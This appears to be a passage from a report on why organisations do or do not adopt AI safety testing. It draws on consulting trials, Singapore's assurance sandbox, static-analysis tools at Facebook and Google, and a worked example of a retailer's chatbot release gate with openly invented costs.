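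In both successful trials, consultants looked at each firm's own operations before recommending anything, worked with the staff who would have to carry out the changes, and came back repeatedly over several months to see what had happened. Neither trial tested these practices separately, so the results don't show which of them mattered. The comparison firms also had a diagnostic, so the trials measured what months of help add to a diagnostic, not the value of the diagnostic itself. Results from the group version in Colombia also suggest that the consultant need not be on site most of the time, provided that the firm has to show what it has done.

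Following this pattern, a consultant for the retailer would first read the chatbot's conversations and any complaints about it. The engineer and the customer-service manager would write the test cases themselves, and the consultant would correct them. A month later, the consultant would return and ask to see the latest results and any changes the retailer had made, much as the Colombian consultants asked for photographs. A one-day course on Inspect might include some practice at writing test cases, but it would include none of the other steps.

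### Singapore's pairing of deployers and testers

The nearest AI equivalent is Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which the non-profit AI Verify Foundation launched in February 2025 with its parent, the government agency for digital industries. "Assurance" here means checking an AI system and giving others grounds to trust it. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes how the pilot matched 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms from Singapore and eight other places. Every system had to be in use or heading for use, and the tester had to examine the whole application, not only the language model inside it.

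Twelve of the 17 applications served the deployers' own staff, and five served outsiders. Most deployers wanted to test for accuracy and robustness, compliance with their industry's rules, and harmful content. The testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check outward-facing systems for harmful content. They usually needed test data made for the particular application, which no deployer already had. Working out what to test also took considerable effort. Practitioners in Harvey and colleagues' study described much the same problems, so these problems remain when a deployer brings in a specialist, but the specialist provides people who have solved them before.

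One participant was Changi General Hospital, which had built a system to summarise reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples and recommend next steps under American guidelines. The consulting company SoftServe tested whether the summaries were accurate and followed the guidelines. The lessons in AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) include having the system cite the passage behind each fact, so that a clinician can check it more easily, and send cases to a person when its confidence is low. A hospital could make both changes without retraining a model.

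Outside testers may get to see little of the system they are testing. When the testing firm Verify AI examined an insurer's chatbot that gave advice on safe driving, the insurer did not tell the testers which version of the underlying model it used or what guardrails it had added (AI Verify Foundation, 2025). The testers could still find wrong answers by asking questions, but they would struggle to tell whether the model, the guardrails or the 200-page driving guide behind the chatbot had caused them. The insurer's staff would have to work that out themselves.

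The pilot became a permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. Testing lasts up to three months, and AI Verify Foundation offers guidance, introductions to testers and limited funding. Participants get a published case study but no regulatory approval. By May 2026 the scheme had covered 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The latest cohort had 13 pairs of deployers and testers, so the total probably includes the 17 from the original pilot. At that rate the scheme reaches about two deployers a month.

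The later cases are also specific to their settings. Fourtitude, an Asian technology company, had a customer-service chatbot tested for mishandling religion, race, politics and royalty, as well as for the usual faults. *AI Assurance Reflections, Insights and Readiness for 2026*, from AI Verify Foundation, reports that the company learned that a deployer cannot copy guardrails from elsewhere without adapting them. AI Verify Foundation also reports that JobStreet, a recruitment site, tested a feature that tells people how well they match a job and learned that very strict guardrails can make its output less useful. A deployer that learns this during a test can loosen the guardrails, whereas one that learns it from annoyed users may switch them off.

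None of this shows that the scheme increased anyone's use of safety tools. The Foundation's reports describe what the testers did and what the participants learned, but include no comparison group of similar deployers without a tester. The participants volunteered, and the Foundation advertises the scheme partly as a chance to showcase their efforts, so some would surely have tested their systems anyway. Applicants must also offer something new to the Foundation's body of knowledge. That requirement suits a scheme meant to inform future standards, but it leaves out typical deployers with ordinary chatbots.

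Every participant that completed its test reached the third step on the scale of uptake. To reach the fourth, it would have to test most of its other systems after the tester had left. The pilot's rules required an outside party to do the testing, which is sensible for getting an independent verdict but could be a drawback for teaching the deployer, because the testers may learn the most. The Indian and Colombian consultants, by contrast, left the work to the firms' own managers.

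Encouragingly, Changi General Hospital returned for the 2026 cohort with a different system, a chatbot that helps junior doctors look up clinical guidelines, and a different tester, Guardrails AI. The treated Indian firms were also more likely to be using consultants years later, according to the Innovation Growth Lab, and the Colombian case studies suggest that firms become more willing to pay for advice once they have tried it. One hospital is only an anecdote, but the Foundation could easily collect better evidence by asking all the pilot's participants how many of their systems they have tested since, and who did the testing.

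Participants asked for more training, chances to compare notes, common standards and a way to tell good testers from bad ones. In AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, Nicolas Miailhe of the testing company PRISM Eval complained about the cost and complexity of testing for organisations without much expertise or money. Singapore has begun to address the quality of testers with an accreditation programme announced in May 2026. Accreditation should help deployers that have already decided to hire a tester, but not those that see no reason to hire one.

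### British support for the testing trade

Britain has concentrated on the supply of testers. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, counts 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024. Independent testers are a relatively small part of that market. The department sees them as especially useful to firms that lack the skills in-house.

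The UK government committed in the roadmap to a consortium to work towards a recognised profession, a framework of the skills the work requires, and a fund for new methods. The consortium began work in June 2026 with BCS, the professional body for computing, as reported in Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). The £11 million fund will pay for research, pilot projects and prototypes, according to OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026). An earlier round of public funding, described in UKRI's *£19 million to accelerate trustworthy and responsible AI*, went to 21 projects, including some on language models for customer service.

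Better testers and methods would help, but most of this money does not go to deployers, and a shortage of testers is only one of their obstacles. A report from Imperial College London on British defence and security found that skills shortages and a wish for independent testing increased demand for outside assurance. It also found that confusion about what suppliers were offering, barriers to sharing information, lack of money and slow procurement held buyers back. Defence is an unusual customer, but information barriers also exist outside it, as when the insurer in Singapore kept its guardrails secret from its tester.

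To find out whether its support increases testing, the British government could count the deployers that run a local evaluation for the first time and are still running one a year later. This would be much more informative than the number of assurance companies, which could grow because firms that already test start to buy more.

### How far the factory evidence carries over

The practices in India and Colombia raised the profits of the firms that adopted them, and energy projects lower a factory's own bills. But much of the benefit of a safety tool may go to customers or strangers, and advice cannot change who benefits.

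Suppose a consultant shows the retailer that its chatbot promises refunds the retailer does not owe about as often as it refuses refunds the retailer does owe. Fixing the first mistake saves money, while fixing the second costs money, at least until customers complain or go elsewhere. Even knowing about both, a manager who thinks like the owners of those American factories will fix the first and find reasons to postpone the second. The retailer lacked an incentive to fix the second mistake all along, but this was not apparent until it knew about the mistake.

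A firm may forgo tests that would save it money because the savings come too slowly. If setting up the tests costs $10,000 and prevents $6,000 a year in mistaken refunds, the retailer recovers its money in 20 months, which is too slow for a firm that insists on 15. A $2,500 grant would cut the wait to 15 months. Since the factories responded more strongly to initial costs than to later savings, paying for a deployer's first round of tests might encourage testing more than telling it about the losses it could avoid.

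The factory owners could also see more easily that the changes worked, because defects fell within months. A safety tool may prevent an incident that would have happened once in five years, and a manager who sees nothing happen can reasonably doubt that the testing is useful. The firms in India abandoned about half the practices even though those practices were profitable. Firms that see no return from safety testing could drop it faster, particularly if the one person who cared about it changes jobs.

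However, a deployer may need much less help than a textile mill did. The Indian consultants tried to change how an entire plant ran, whereas the retailer needs to learn to write 30 test cases, read the results and decide what should block a release. That might take a specialist days rather than months. Nobody has run a trial to test this, and the Colombian results suggest that one should include group as well as individual advice.

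## Fitting the tool into work the firm already does

A specialist can teach the retailer's staff to write good test cases and read the results, yet six months later nobody may have run the tests. The staff could still pass the practical task, so more training would not help. They need a set time each week to run the tests and a rule about what happens if the chatbot fails them.

### Potential and realised capacity

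In *Absorptive Capacity: A Review, Reconceptualization, and Extension*, Zahra and George (2002) divide absorptive capacity into potential and realised capacity. Potential capacity is a firm's ability to acquire and assimilate (analyse and understand) outside knowledge. Realised capacity is its ability to transform that knowledge, by combining it with what the firm already knows, and to exploit it in its operations. A firm with plenty of potential capacity but little realised capacity learns things it never uses. At the retailer, being able to explain an Inspect log is potential capacity, while turning last year's complaints into test cases and acting on the results is realised capacity.

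The arrangements that help a firm understand a tool seem to differ from those that help it act on the results. Jansen, van den Bosch and Volberda (2005), in *Managing Potential and Realized Absorptive Capacity*, studied 462 units of a financial services firm. Links between departments, participation in decisions and job rotation were mainly associated with higher potential capacity. Close ties among colleagues, and practices that teach newcomers the firm's ways, were mainly associated with higher realised capacity. If that holds elsewhere, a working group drawn from engineering, legal and customer service would help the retailer understand a tool but do less to get the results acted on. These are correlations from a single firm, though.

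Todorova and Durisin objected in 2007 that transformation is an alternative to assimilation, not a step after it. People assimilate an idea that fits what they already believe. If it doesn't fit, they have to change their beliefs before they can understand it. The retailer's engineers are used to software tests that give the same result every time, so a chatbot that passes a case eight times out of ten doesn't fit what they expect of a test. They may come to understand such a result only when they have to decide whether to release the chatbot. On this view, a firm shouldn't wait until its staff fully understand a tool before using it, and the line between potential and realised capacity is less clear than Zahra and George drew it. Their distinction is still a useful reminder to ask separately whether a firm understands a tool and whether it acts on that understanding.

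Todorova and Durisin also added power to the model, because new knowledge can threaten somebody's position. In *Absorptive Capacity: A Process Perspective*, Easterby-Smith, Graça and colleagues (2008) followed a British internet company of about 200 people that had bought a competitor. The buyer relied on cold calls, while the competitor was better at selling to existing customers. The training manager and the sales manager both understood the competitor's method, but only the training manager wanted to copy it. Senior managers backed the training manager, and the sales manager left. A safety test that can delay a release also gives one person power over another's work, so an assessor should find out who would lose from it.

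### The same analysis, overnight and during review

Facebook's Infer, a program that looks for faults in other programs' code without running it, is the clearest case of a tool that became useful when its reports arrived at a better time. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company first ran Infer every night on all the code of its Android app. The Infer team went through the results and assigned 20 to 30 faults to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. Developers acted on almost none of the reports, even though the team believed that fewer than 20% were false alarms.

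The team then moved Infer into code review, where colleagues read a proposed change before it joins the shared code. Infer ran on each change, typically within 15 to 20 minutes, and posted its findings as review comments. After the move, developers fixed more than 70% of the faults it reported, though the analysis and the rate of false alarms were unchanged.

Facebook's developers were not surprised. A developer who gets a report about old code has to stop their current task and work out the context of another one, and may never have worked on that code. A report during review goes to the person who wrote the change, who still has it in mind and has probably just introduced the fault.

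This was not a controlled experiment. The nightly runs covered old faults as well as new ones, while code review comments normally covered only new ones. Old faults may matter less, because testing and use have already exposed many of the serious ones. The nightly sample was also small. Even if developers had been willing to fix 10% of the nightly reports, a batch of 25 would have produced one fix or none about a quarter of the time. But neither the old faults nor the small sample comes close to explaining a gap of 70 percentage points.

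Batches of reports can work when reading them is somebody's job. Facebook's security engineers use a second tool, Zoncolan, partly this way. They search and sort its alarms outside code review, then create tasks for product teams when a fault is serious enough. Zoncolan also sends some alarms to the security engineer on call while a change is under review. Across all its uses, including automatic comments in code review, Zoncolan detected 43% of the company's severe security bugs. A bank with a model-risk team can reasonably send that team a monthly evaluation report, but the same report would probably go unread at the retailer.

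### How many false alarms people will tolerate

Google tried the same move into code review, and it failed at first. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski and colleagues, 2018) describes three attempts to get engineers to use FindBugs, a tool that looks for faults in Java programs. The first was a dashboard of nightly results, which few people opened. For the second, the team filed reports of the most important faults, and in 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing the tool's warnings. They reviewed 3,954 and fixed 640, or 16%. Many of the other warnings pointed to real faults that weren't worth the trouble of fixing.

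Google's third attempt put the warnings into code review. The company dropped it in 2011, partly because false alarms had damaged the tool's credibility and partly because each developer could filter the comments, so colleagues saw different results. Fitting a tool into existing work evidently isn't enough if people don't trust it.

Google's later system, Tricorder, also shows its findings in code review, but it limits false alarms. Reviewers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" beside each finding. When any analysis program's "Not useful" ratio goes above 10%, the Tricorder team switches that program off until its author improves it. By January 2018, Tricorder was checking about 50,000 changes a day. Reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, while "Not useful" received 250 clicks a day.

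Google counts a report as an "effective" false positive whenever the developer takes no useful action, even if the report is correct. About once a week, a developer complained that one check was wrong. The check was right every time, but the developers had misunderstood its message. The team reworded the message, and the complaints stopped. A deployer could apply the same rule to a guardrail whose alerts customer-service staff keep dismissing. The alerts may be accurate but need clearer wording.

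Google allows no effective false positives in checks that stop a program from being built. Before turning on such a check, it fixes every existing instance of the fault so that old mistakes don't block anyone's work. It uses blocking errors because developers ignored warnings.

Other firms may tolerate more or fewer false alarms than Google's 10%. Google counts a report as a false alarm if developers leave it unfixed. By that definition, nearly 30% of Infer's reports during review were false alarms, yet Facebook kept running it. Distefano and colleagues explain that they tolerate more false alarms when missing a fault would be worse. Crashes in a phone app are hard to repair because users have to download the new version, and privacy faults can expose people's data. A retailer could likewise accept more false alarms about leaked addresses than about a chatbot's tone.

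None of these tools tested an AI system. A failed chatbot test is harder to act on than a comment pointing to a faulty line of code, because the engineer may not know which sentence of the prompt caused the bad reply. A deployer will therefore probably fix fewer than 70% of the faults it finds. But fit is also a problem in AI. Deng and colleagues found that responsible AI toolkits and guidelines still poorly match practitioners' products and ways of working, and they call for designing and evaluating such tools as part of real workflows.

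### What happened after 73 city trials

Evidence about routines also comes from a larger sample, in American cities. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural science to public services. Each trial tested a letter, email or similar message, such as a simpler reminder to pay a traffic fine. Two to six years later, the city department had used a tested version again in only 27% of cases, even though the cities had helped to design the messages, the messages were cheap to send, and the results came from the cities' own residents.

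Adoption depended mainly on whether the city had been sending a similar message before the trial. How well the message had worked made little difference. Cities adopted 30% of the messages with a clear positive effect and 25% of those with no effect or a negative one.

| | Trials | Adopted | Share adopted | Experts' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trial changed an existing message | 21 | 14 | 67% | 41% |
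| The trial introduced a new message | 52 | 6 | 12% | 30% |

DellaVigna and colleagues collected the forecasts from 118 researchers and practitioners, who expected a much smaller gap.

Of the four explanations they considered, they favour inertia. A city that already sends a bill has the staff and the schedule, and only needs to change the wording. A new message needs someone to start the whole process again, and where cities dropped one, they generally sent nothing in its place. The cost of printing and postage is unlikely to explain the gap, which was similar for online messages that cost almost nothing. Departments that already send messages might be better run, but the gap also appeared between trials within the same city. Hidden differences, such as political concerns, are harder to rule out, although adjusting for the known features of the trials did not shrink the gap.

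The trials were not randomly assigned to old and new messages, and cities presumably already send the messages they most need. The result may therefore partly mean that organisations keep doing what they cannot avoid. If so, a deployer could still benefit by attaching its safety test to a step that nobody can skip.

When asked what would help them adopt successful messages, city employees ranked priority from decision-makers first, and stronger evidence and simple reminders last. People can be wrong about what would change their behaviour, but these answers fit the adoption rates. A retailer that has stopped running its tests probably won't resume them because of another paper on the merits of testing.

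### The surgical checklist

A routine can also spread widely without producing the expected benefit. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has an operating team confirm points aloud, such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether antibiotics have been given. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues introduced the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%.

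Ontario then pressed all its hospitals to use a checklist by making them publicly report how often they used it. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The adjusted death rate was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

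One explanation is that Ontario's teams completed the checklist without having the discussions it was meant to prompt. Hospitals reported very high compliance, but the figures were self-reported. Another is that Ontario had less to gain, since its death rate was already lower than the eight hospitals' rate after they adopted the checklist. The 2009 study may also have overstated the checklist's effect. It compared each hospital only with its own past, so its result would have included the effect of anything else that improved care at the time, including the presence of researchers.

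Chance variation in the Ontario data cannot explain the difference between the two studies. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, which is consistent with a worthwhile benefit but not with the near-halving found in 2009. The other explanations may all be partly true, and they can't be separated using these two studies alone.

Under either explanation, a completed form is weak evidence of safety, but the two have different implications for a deployer. If the Ontario teams were only going through the motions, a firm that orders staff to test should also watch how they do it. If Ontario had little room to improve, a firm with few faults should expect little benefit from even a well-run test.

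### Attaching an AI test to existing work

A deployer can start by listing the events that could change how its AI system behaves and finding out what staff already do when each one happens. The retailer's list might look like this.

| Event | What staff already do | What the retailer adds |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer changes the chatbot's prompt | A colleague reviews the change | The test cases run automatically, and the result appears beside the change |
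| The returns policy changes | Customer service updates its guidance | The same person updates the chatbot's policy text and the test answers |
| The supplier updates the model | Often nothing | The retailer stays on a fixed version where it can, and treats a switch as a release |
| A customer complains about a false promise | The weekly complaints meeting discusses it | Someone at the meeting turns it into a test case |
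| A guardrail blocks far more replies than usual | Nothing | The engineer on call gets an alert with sample conversations |

In the first two rows, the retailer only changes the content of work that staff already do, as the cities did when they reworded a bill. The supplier's update is riskier because it may not pass through any of the retailer's own procedures. If the supplier does not offer fixed versions, the retailer can run the tests every night and report only the cases that have started to fail since the previous night, which avoids the fault of Facebook's nightly list.

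The tests should start automatically, but they still need an owner who repairs them when they break. An engineer is the natural choice, with someone else to cover holidays.

Alerts need an owner too. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) reports that an engineer there could easily have hundreds of tasks waiting, so an important warning could get lost among trivial ones. When a task passed through three or more owners, reassigning it took about half the total time to resolution. One remedy was a button marked "I'm not the right owner", which sent the task to the next likely person. A retailer with a single chatbot does not need the software, but it can give every alert one named recipient, who can pass it on in a few seconds.

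### Who can stop a release

Chang and colleagues found that 74% of US hospitals with predictive AI in 2024 named more than one body as accountable for evaluating it. More than half named at least three, and a quarter named four. Department leaders and the committee that oversees decision-support software were common answers.

Chang and colleagues compare this with banking, where good practice calls for three lines of defence: the staff who use a model, a risk team and internal auditors. Different bodies can also notice different faults. A department head may know that nurses have begun to ignore an alert, while IT staff may know that the model's laboratory data has stopped arriving. On this reading, the hospitals that named four bodies are more careful than the others.

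The less favourable reading is that each body assumes another is doing the work. Facebook's lost time on reassigned tasks gives some support to this reading, although those tasks passed from one owner to the next, while the hospitals' bodies share responsibility at the same time. In the same survey, 15% of hospitals answered "don't know" when asked whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy. This also counts against the favourable reading, because it suggests that respondents could not always find the answer even when someone was formally accountable.

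The banking comparison holds only if each body has its own job, which an assessor can't tell from the number of bodies. The assessor can find out by asking each body separately who could switch off the sepsis model tonight. If they all name the same person, the extra bodies are probably a strength. If the committee and the department head name each other, the hospital has nobody who can act quickly.

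The retailer's most important decision is what happens after a failed test if nobody acts. If the test only produces a report, the release goes ahead unless someone steps in to stop it, perhaps against the wishes of a more senior colleague. Google's experience with ignored warnings suggests that a failed test should block the release automatically. The retailer then needs to name a person who can override the block, such as the head of customer service, and have that person write down the reason.

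### A release gate and what it costs

A release gate is an automatic check that a new version of a system must pass before it goes live. Suppose the retailer builds one from its 30 test cases and runs each case ten times. A single failure on the case about another customer's order still blocks the release. For the other 29 cases, the retailer wants to know what its limit of two failures would cost over a year.

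The retailer makes about 100 changes a year to the chatbot. Suppose that 95 of them are sound, meaning that the chatbot gives a wrong reply 1% of the time on each case, which the retailer can live with. The other five each introduce a fault that spoils 30% of the replies to one case. Every block takes three hours of staff time, two for an engineer and one for the customer-service manager. The retailer is choosing between three rules:

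| What blocks a release | False alarms a year | Hours spent on them | Faults caught, out of 5 | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One failure in ten runs | 90 | 270 | 4.9 | 95% |
| Two failures in ten runs | 11 | 33 | 4.3 | 72% |
| Two failures in ten runs, then at least two more in 20 further runs of that case | 0.2 | Under 1 | 4.2 | 5% |

The second rule blocks only about 12% of sound releases, but nearly three quarters of its alarms are false because sound releases are so much more common than faulty ones. Engineers would judge the gate by its share of false alarms, just as reviewers at Google judge an analysis program by how many of its findings are useless.

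The third rule removes almost all the false alarms, misses hardly any more of the serious faults, and needs only 20 extra chatbot replies per suspect case. It is weaker on milder faults. A fault that spoils 10% of the replies to a case has a 26% chance of being caught under the second rule and 16% under the third. Because the gate tests the chatbot again at every release, a fault that persists through ten releases has about an 83% chance of being caught. But ten releases take about five weeks, and customers would see the fault in the meantime.

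Rerunning a case helps only against random failures. If the grading model marks a correct answer as wrong, it will probably do so again in the next 20 runs. Whoever investigates each block should therefore record whether the chatbot or the test was at fault. A case that has raised two false alarms should stop blocking releases until someone repairs it.

Reading the results takes ten minutes per release, or about 17 hours a year. Updating the cases takes a day every three months, or 32 hours a year. Investigating the four or so real faults takes another 13 hours. Under the third rule, the gate therefore takes about 62 hours a year, a little over a week and a half of one person's time. The error rates and hours are invented, but a firm can replace them with its own figures after a few months.

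The retailer should run the gate silently for a month before letting it block anything, and fix whatever already fails, as Google does before it turns on a blocking check. The retailer makes only eight or nine releases in a month, which is too few to confirm such a low rate of false alarms but enough to notice if the gate would block half of them.

### Signs of use without effect

A tool can run on schedule for years without influencing anyone, and counting its reports won't reveal this. Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues warn in *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives* that counting recommendations rewards noisy rules and ignores how developers respond. They also consider the share of faults that people fix an imperfect measure. One problem is that staff can raise the share by fixing trivial faults and leaving the difficult ones. Facebook looked for "meaningful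 action" on each alert, such as a person's comment or an attached code change, and removed the automated reporters that seldom prompted any.

An assessor can look for several signs:

| Sign | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody opens the reports | They arrive outside anyone's normal work | Look at the access log for the past three months |
| The tests never fail | The cases are too easy, or the test has stopped working | Introduce a fault on purpose |
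| Staff close alerts within seconds | Too many are false or unclear | Reread 20 closed alerts with the person who closed them |
| Managers override every block | The threshold is wrong, or the gate has no backing | Read the written reasons |
| The limit changes just after a failure | The release date matters more than the result | Compare the dates of the two |
| The same complaint keeps returning | Nobody turns complaints into test cases | Search the cases for last month's worst complaint |

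Some of these signs can be harmless. A mature chatbot that rarely changes might legitimately pass every test for a year. But if the retailer introduces five serious faults a year, a working gate would miss all five in only about one year in 10,000. If the record is still clean, either the releases are better than the retailer thought or the gate is broken.

Introducing a fault on purpose tests the people as well as the software. One engineer submits a change that deletes the refund policy from the chatbot's instructions, while a second stands ready to stop it before it reaches customers. The assessor notes whether the gate blocks the change, who receives the alert and how long that person takes to respond. If the alert goes to someone who has left the company, the retailer can correct the name the same day. If the right person sees the alert and approves the release anyway, the assessor should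 ask what they stood to lose by delaying it.

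## Complementary investments and who can supply them

A firm can have trained staff, a suitable tool and a suitable time in the working week to use it, and still get nothing from the tool because a supporting investment is missing. The retailer took 10 of its 30 test cases from customers' complaints. If nobody had kept those conversations, staff would have had to guess what to test. Staff also need a safe copy of the order system to test against, and someone with time to read the chatbot's replies.

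### When two investments pay only together

Two investments are complements when doing more of one raises the return on doing more of the other. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of research on organisations, applies this definition to activities in general.

Suppose the retailer is considering a test suite that would cost $6,000 a year. It is also considering logging the chatbot's conversations and having a customer-service worker read a sample each week, which would cost $8,000 a year. The table shows invented yearly savings after these costs.

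| | No log | Log and weekly reading |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | $0 | −$3,000 |
| Tests | −$2,000 | +$8,000 |

Tests alone save $4,000, because staff guess at the test cases and miss most of the faults that customers meet. The log alone saves $5,000, because later releases bring back many of the faults that staff find and fix. Together they save $22,000, because staff can take test cases from the log and use the tests to stop old faults from returning. The retailer loses $2,000 by adding tests without a log and gains $11,000 by adding them with one, so the log raises the return on testing by $13,000.

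A careful manager could easily pilot the tests for a year, lose $2,000 and cancel them, then try the log, lose $3,000 and cancel that too. Each pilot would correctly show that the tool loses money on its own, but the manager would be left with the wrong impression of what the two are worth together. When a firm reports that a tool it tried did not pay for itself, an assessor should ask what else the firm had in place at the time.

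Complements can cost more than they save. If the log and the tests together saved only $12,000, they would still be complements, because that is more than the $9,000 they save separately, but the retailer would lose $2,000 a year. Some safety measures are substitutes. For example, a guardrail adds little if an employee already reads every reply before the customer sees it.

### Evidence from computers and analytics

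The best evidence on complements comes from older technology. Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, used data on American firms to study computers, reorganised workplaces, and new products and services. They found that the three were complements, both in firms' investment and in their productivity. Firms that adopted them also tended to employ more skilled workers.

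Researchers usually look for two signs that investments are complementary: firms with one are more likely to have the other, and having both raises productivity by more than the sum of their separate effects. The two signs don't always appear together. If most managers already know that the investments work best as a pair, few firms will have only one, which makes the extra gain hard to detect.

Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran (2021), in *The Power of Prediction*, looked for both signs in the use of predictive analytics (statistical models that forecast demand or production, for example) at more than 30,000 American factories. The law required factories to answer the survey, which reduces the concern that those that replied differ from those that didn't. Factories with any of three features were more likely to use predictive analytics and gained more from it.

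| Feature of the factory | Productivity gain from analytics with it | Gain without it |
|---|---|---|
| In the top tenth for accumulated computer equipment | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| In the top quarter for share of staff with a degree | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| Production designed for a steady, efficient flow | 3.1% | 0.1% |

None of the gains in the last column is distinguishable from zero. The evidence for a difference between the two columns is weakest for computer equipment, where the 95% range for that difference runs from just below zero to about 7 percentage points.

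The study's evidence that analytics raised productivity is stronger than its evidence that the three features caused the differences. Government rules determined some of the data that about a quarter of the factories collected, which pushed those factories towards analytics for reasons unrelated to profit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this to test whether analytics raised productivity. Nothing similar pushed factories to hire graduates, so factories with many graduates may have gained more for some other reason. A firm also can't always buy the complement it lacks. For example, hardly any factory changed its type of production in the five years the study covered.

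Buying a tool is also different from using it. Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu (2009), in *Testing Three-Way Complementarities*, found that software for managing staff had little benefit for firms that adopted it without also monitoring performance and tying pay to it. The journal version, *Three-Way Complementarities*, reports that productivity rose when the software went live, not when firms bought it, which could be years earlier. An assessor should therefore not treat the purchase of an evaluation platform as evidence that a firm runs evaluations.

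### Losses before gains

Firms can lose productivity when they adopt AI and gain only later, as they work out what else has to change. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws on census surveys of manufacturers covering 2017 and 2021. After adjustment for many other differences, factories that used one standard deviation more AI had 1.33% lower productivity.

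A second method estimated a loss of about 44%. That estimate applies only to factories whose use of AI depended on whether they had AI expertise, and McElheran and colleagues do not consider it typical. The method also assumes that AI expertise affects productivity only through the use of AI, which nobody can check directly. Both methods point to an early loss, but its size is very uncertain.

The later figures are better. Among younger factories, AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with about 2% more growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Among firms of all ages, the same difference was associated with 0.8% growth in jobs over four years in which manufacturing as a whole lost 1.5%. These figures leave out firms that closed, so they may overstate AI's benefits.

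Older factories suffered most of the early losses, and about half of their loss was associated with abandoning structured management practices that had previously helped them. If the same happens elsewhere, a firm introducing AI may drop the regular reviews that safety testing depends on, just when its new system most needs testing. This is an inference from surveys of factories, which were done before chatbots were common and covered technologies such as machine vision and AI-enabled robots.

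Of the factory managers surveyed, 43% named cost as a barrier to using AI, 28% named the difficulty of finding a use for it, and 12% named a lack of expertise. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, also report that only 22.8% of factories used any AI in 2021, and that more productive factories were no more likely to use it. Managers may underestimate their lack of expertise, as firms with little knowledge often do, and the barriers to using AI may differ from the barriers to testing it. Still, an assessor who offers only training may be addressing a lack of expertise when cost is the more common barrier.

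### What a safety tool needs and what it costs

Most safety tools for language models need some or all of six things. The hours below are invented but consistent with the retailer's release gate.

| Need | What the retailer does | Hours, first year | Hours, later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of the system's behaviour | Connects the recording software, and decides who may read the logs and how long to keep them | 40 | 10 |
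| Labelled local cases | Writes 30 test cases and updates them | 48 | 32 |
| An expert reviewer | Has a customer-service worker read 50 conversations a week | 130 | 130 |
| A test environment | Copies the order system and fills it with made-up customers | 80 | 20 |
| Staff time for the gate | Reads the results and investigates failures | 30 | 30 |
| A way to roll back | Keeps the previous version ready and practises switching to it | 16 | 4 |
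| Total | | 344 | 226 |

The gate, including updates to its cases, takes 62 of the 226 hours in a later year, so a manager who budgets for the gate alone would leave out nearly three quarters of the work.

Computing costs are small compared with staff costs. Running 30 cases ten times for each of 100 releases takes 30,000 replies, or $600 a year if each reply costs two cents to produce and grade. At $60 an hour, staff time costs about $13,600. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed also considered the cost of running their agents negligible compared with the cost of experts such as doctors and senior engineers.

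The retailer would spend about $21,200 in the first year. If the savings of $22,000 a year began only after three months, it would lose about $4,700 that year and then gain about $8,000 a year. The dip is much milder than in the factories, but a manager who judged the project after twelve months would still call it a failure.

Labelled cases can cost far more than this. Pan and colleagues do not give the cost of the test sets that took two of their teams months to build. One specialist working full-time on such a set for three months would spend about 480 hours, more than the retailer's total for its first year.

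Several teams built their test sets gradually. They began with a small set of questions and agreed answers, collected users' conversations once the agent was running, and added cases as experts reviewed them. A firm that does this can launch without a complete test set, but its early customers encounter faults that a larger set would have caught.

A firm can avoid some of these costs by giving its AI system less power. Six of the 20 teams let their agents read information but not change anything. Three others used sandboxes, which are separate environments where mistakes do no harm. One team's agent rewrites old code in a copy of the real system, and the changes go live only after software has checked them. If the retailer's chatbot can look up orders but can't issue refunds, the retailer can use a simpler test environment, though it would still need to check what the chatbot promises.

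Logs copy whatever the system processes, including any confidential data. In Pan and colleagues' study, 69% of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential or sensitive data, although only about 30 people answered that question. A firm that logs every conversation may therefore need a lawyer's time as well as an engineer's.

Benefits other than safety can help justify the cost of the logs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe how Paul O'Neill, the new head of the aluminium company Alcoa, made workers' safety his priority in the late 1980s. The company began to collect far more data on accidents, along with data on how well its equipment and working practices performed. Both safety and productivity improved. The retailer's log might similarly show which products confuse customers, and the sales department might then pay for part of it.

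### Building everything in-house

A firm can build all six itself, and many prefer to. Seventeen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues studied had written their own agent software instead of using a ready-made framework. Some needed to connect it to unusual internal systems, some found the basic program easy to write, and some worked under security rules that banned certain outside software. These teams would probably have to add their own logging and testing too. Ready-made frameworks were more common in the wider survey, where 61% used one.

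Building in-house gives the closest fit but suits large firms best, because much of the cost is the same however many customers a firm has. A shop with a hundredth of the retailer's customers would have fewer conversations to read but need much the same set-up, and it would save about $220 a year instead of $22,000.

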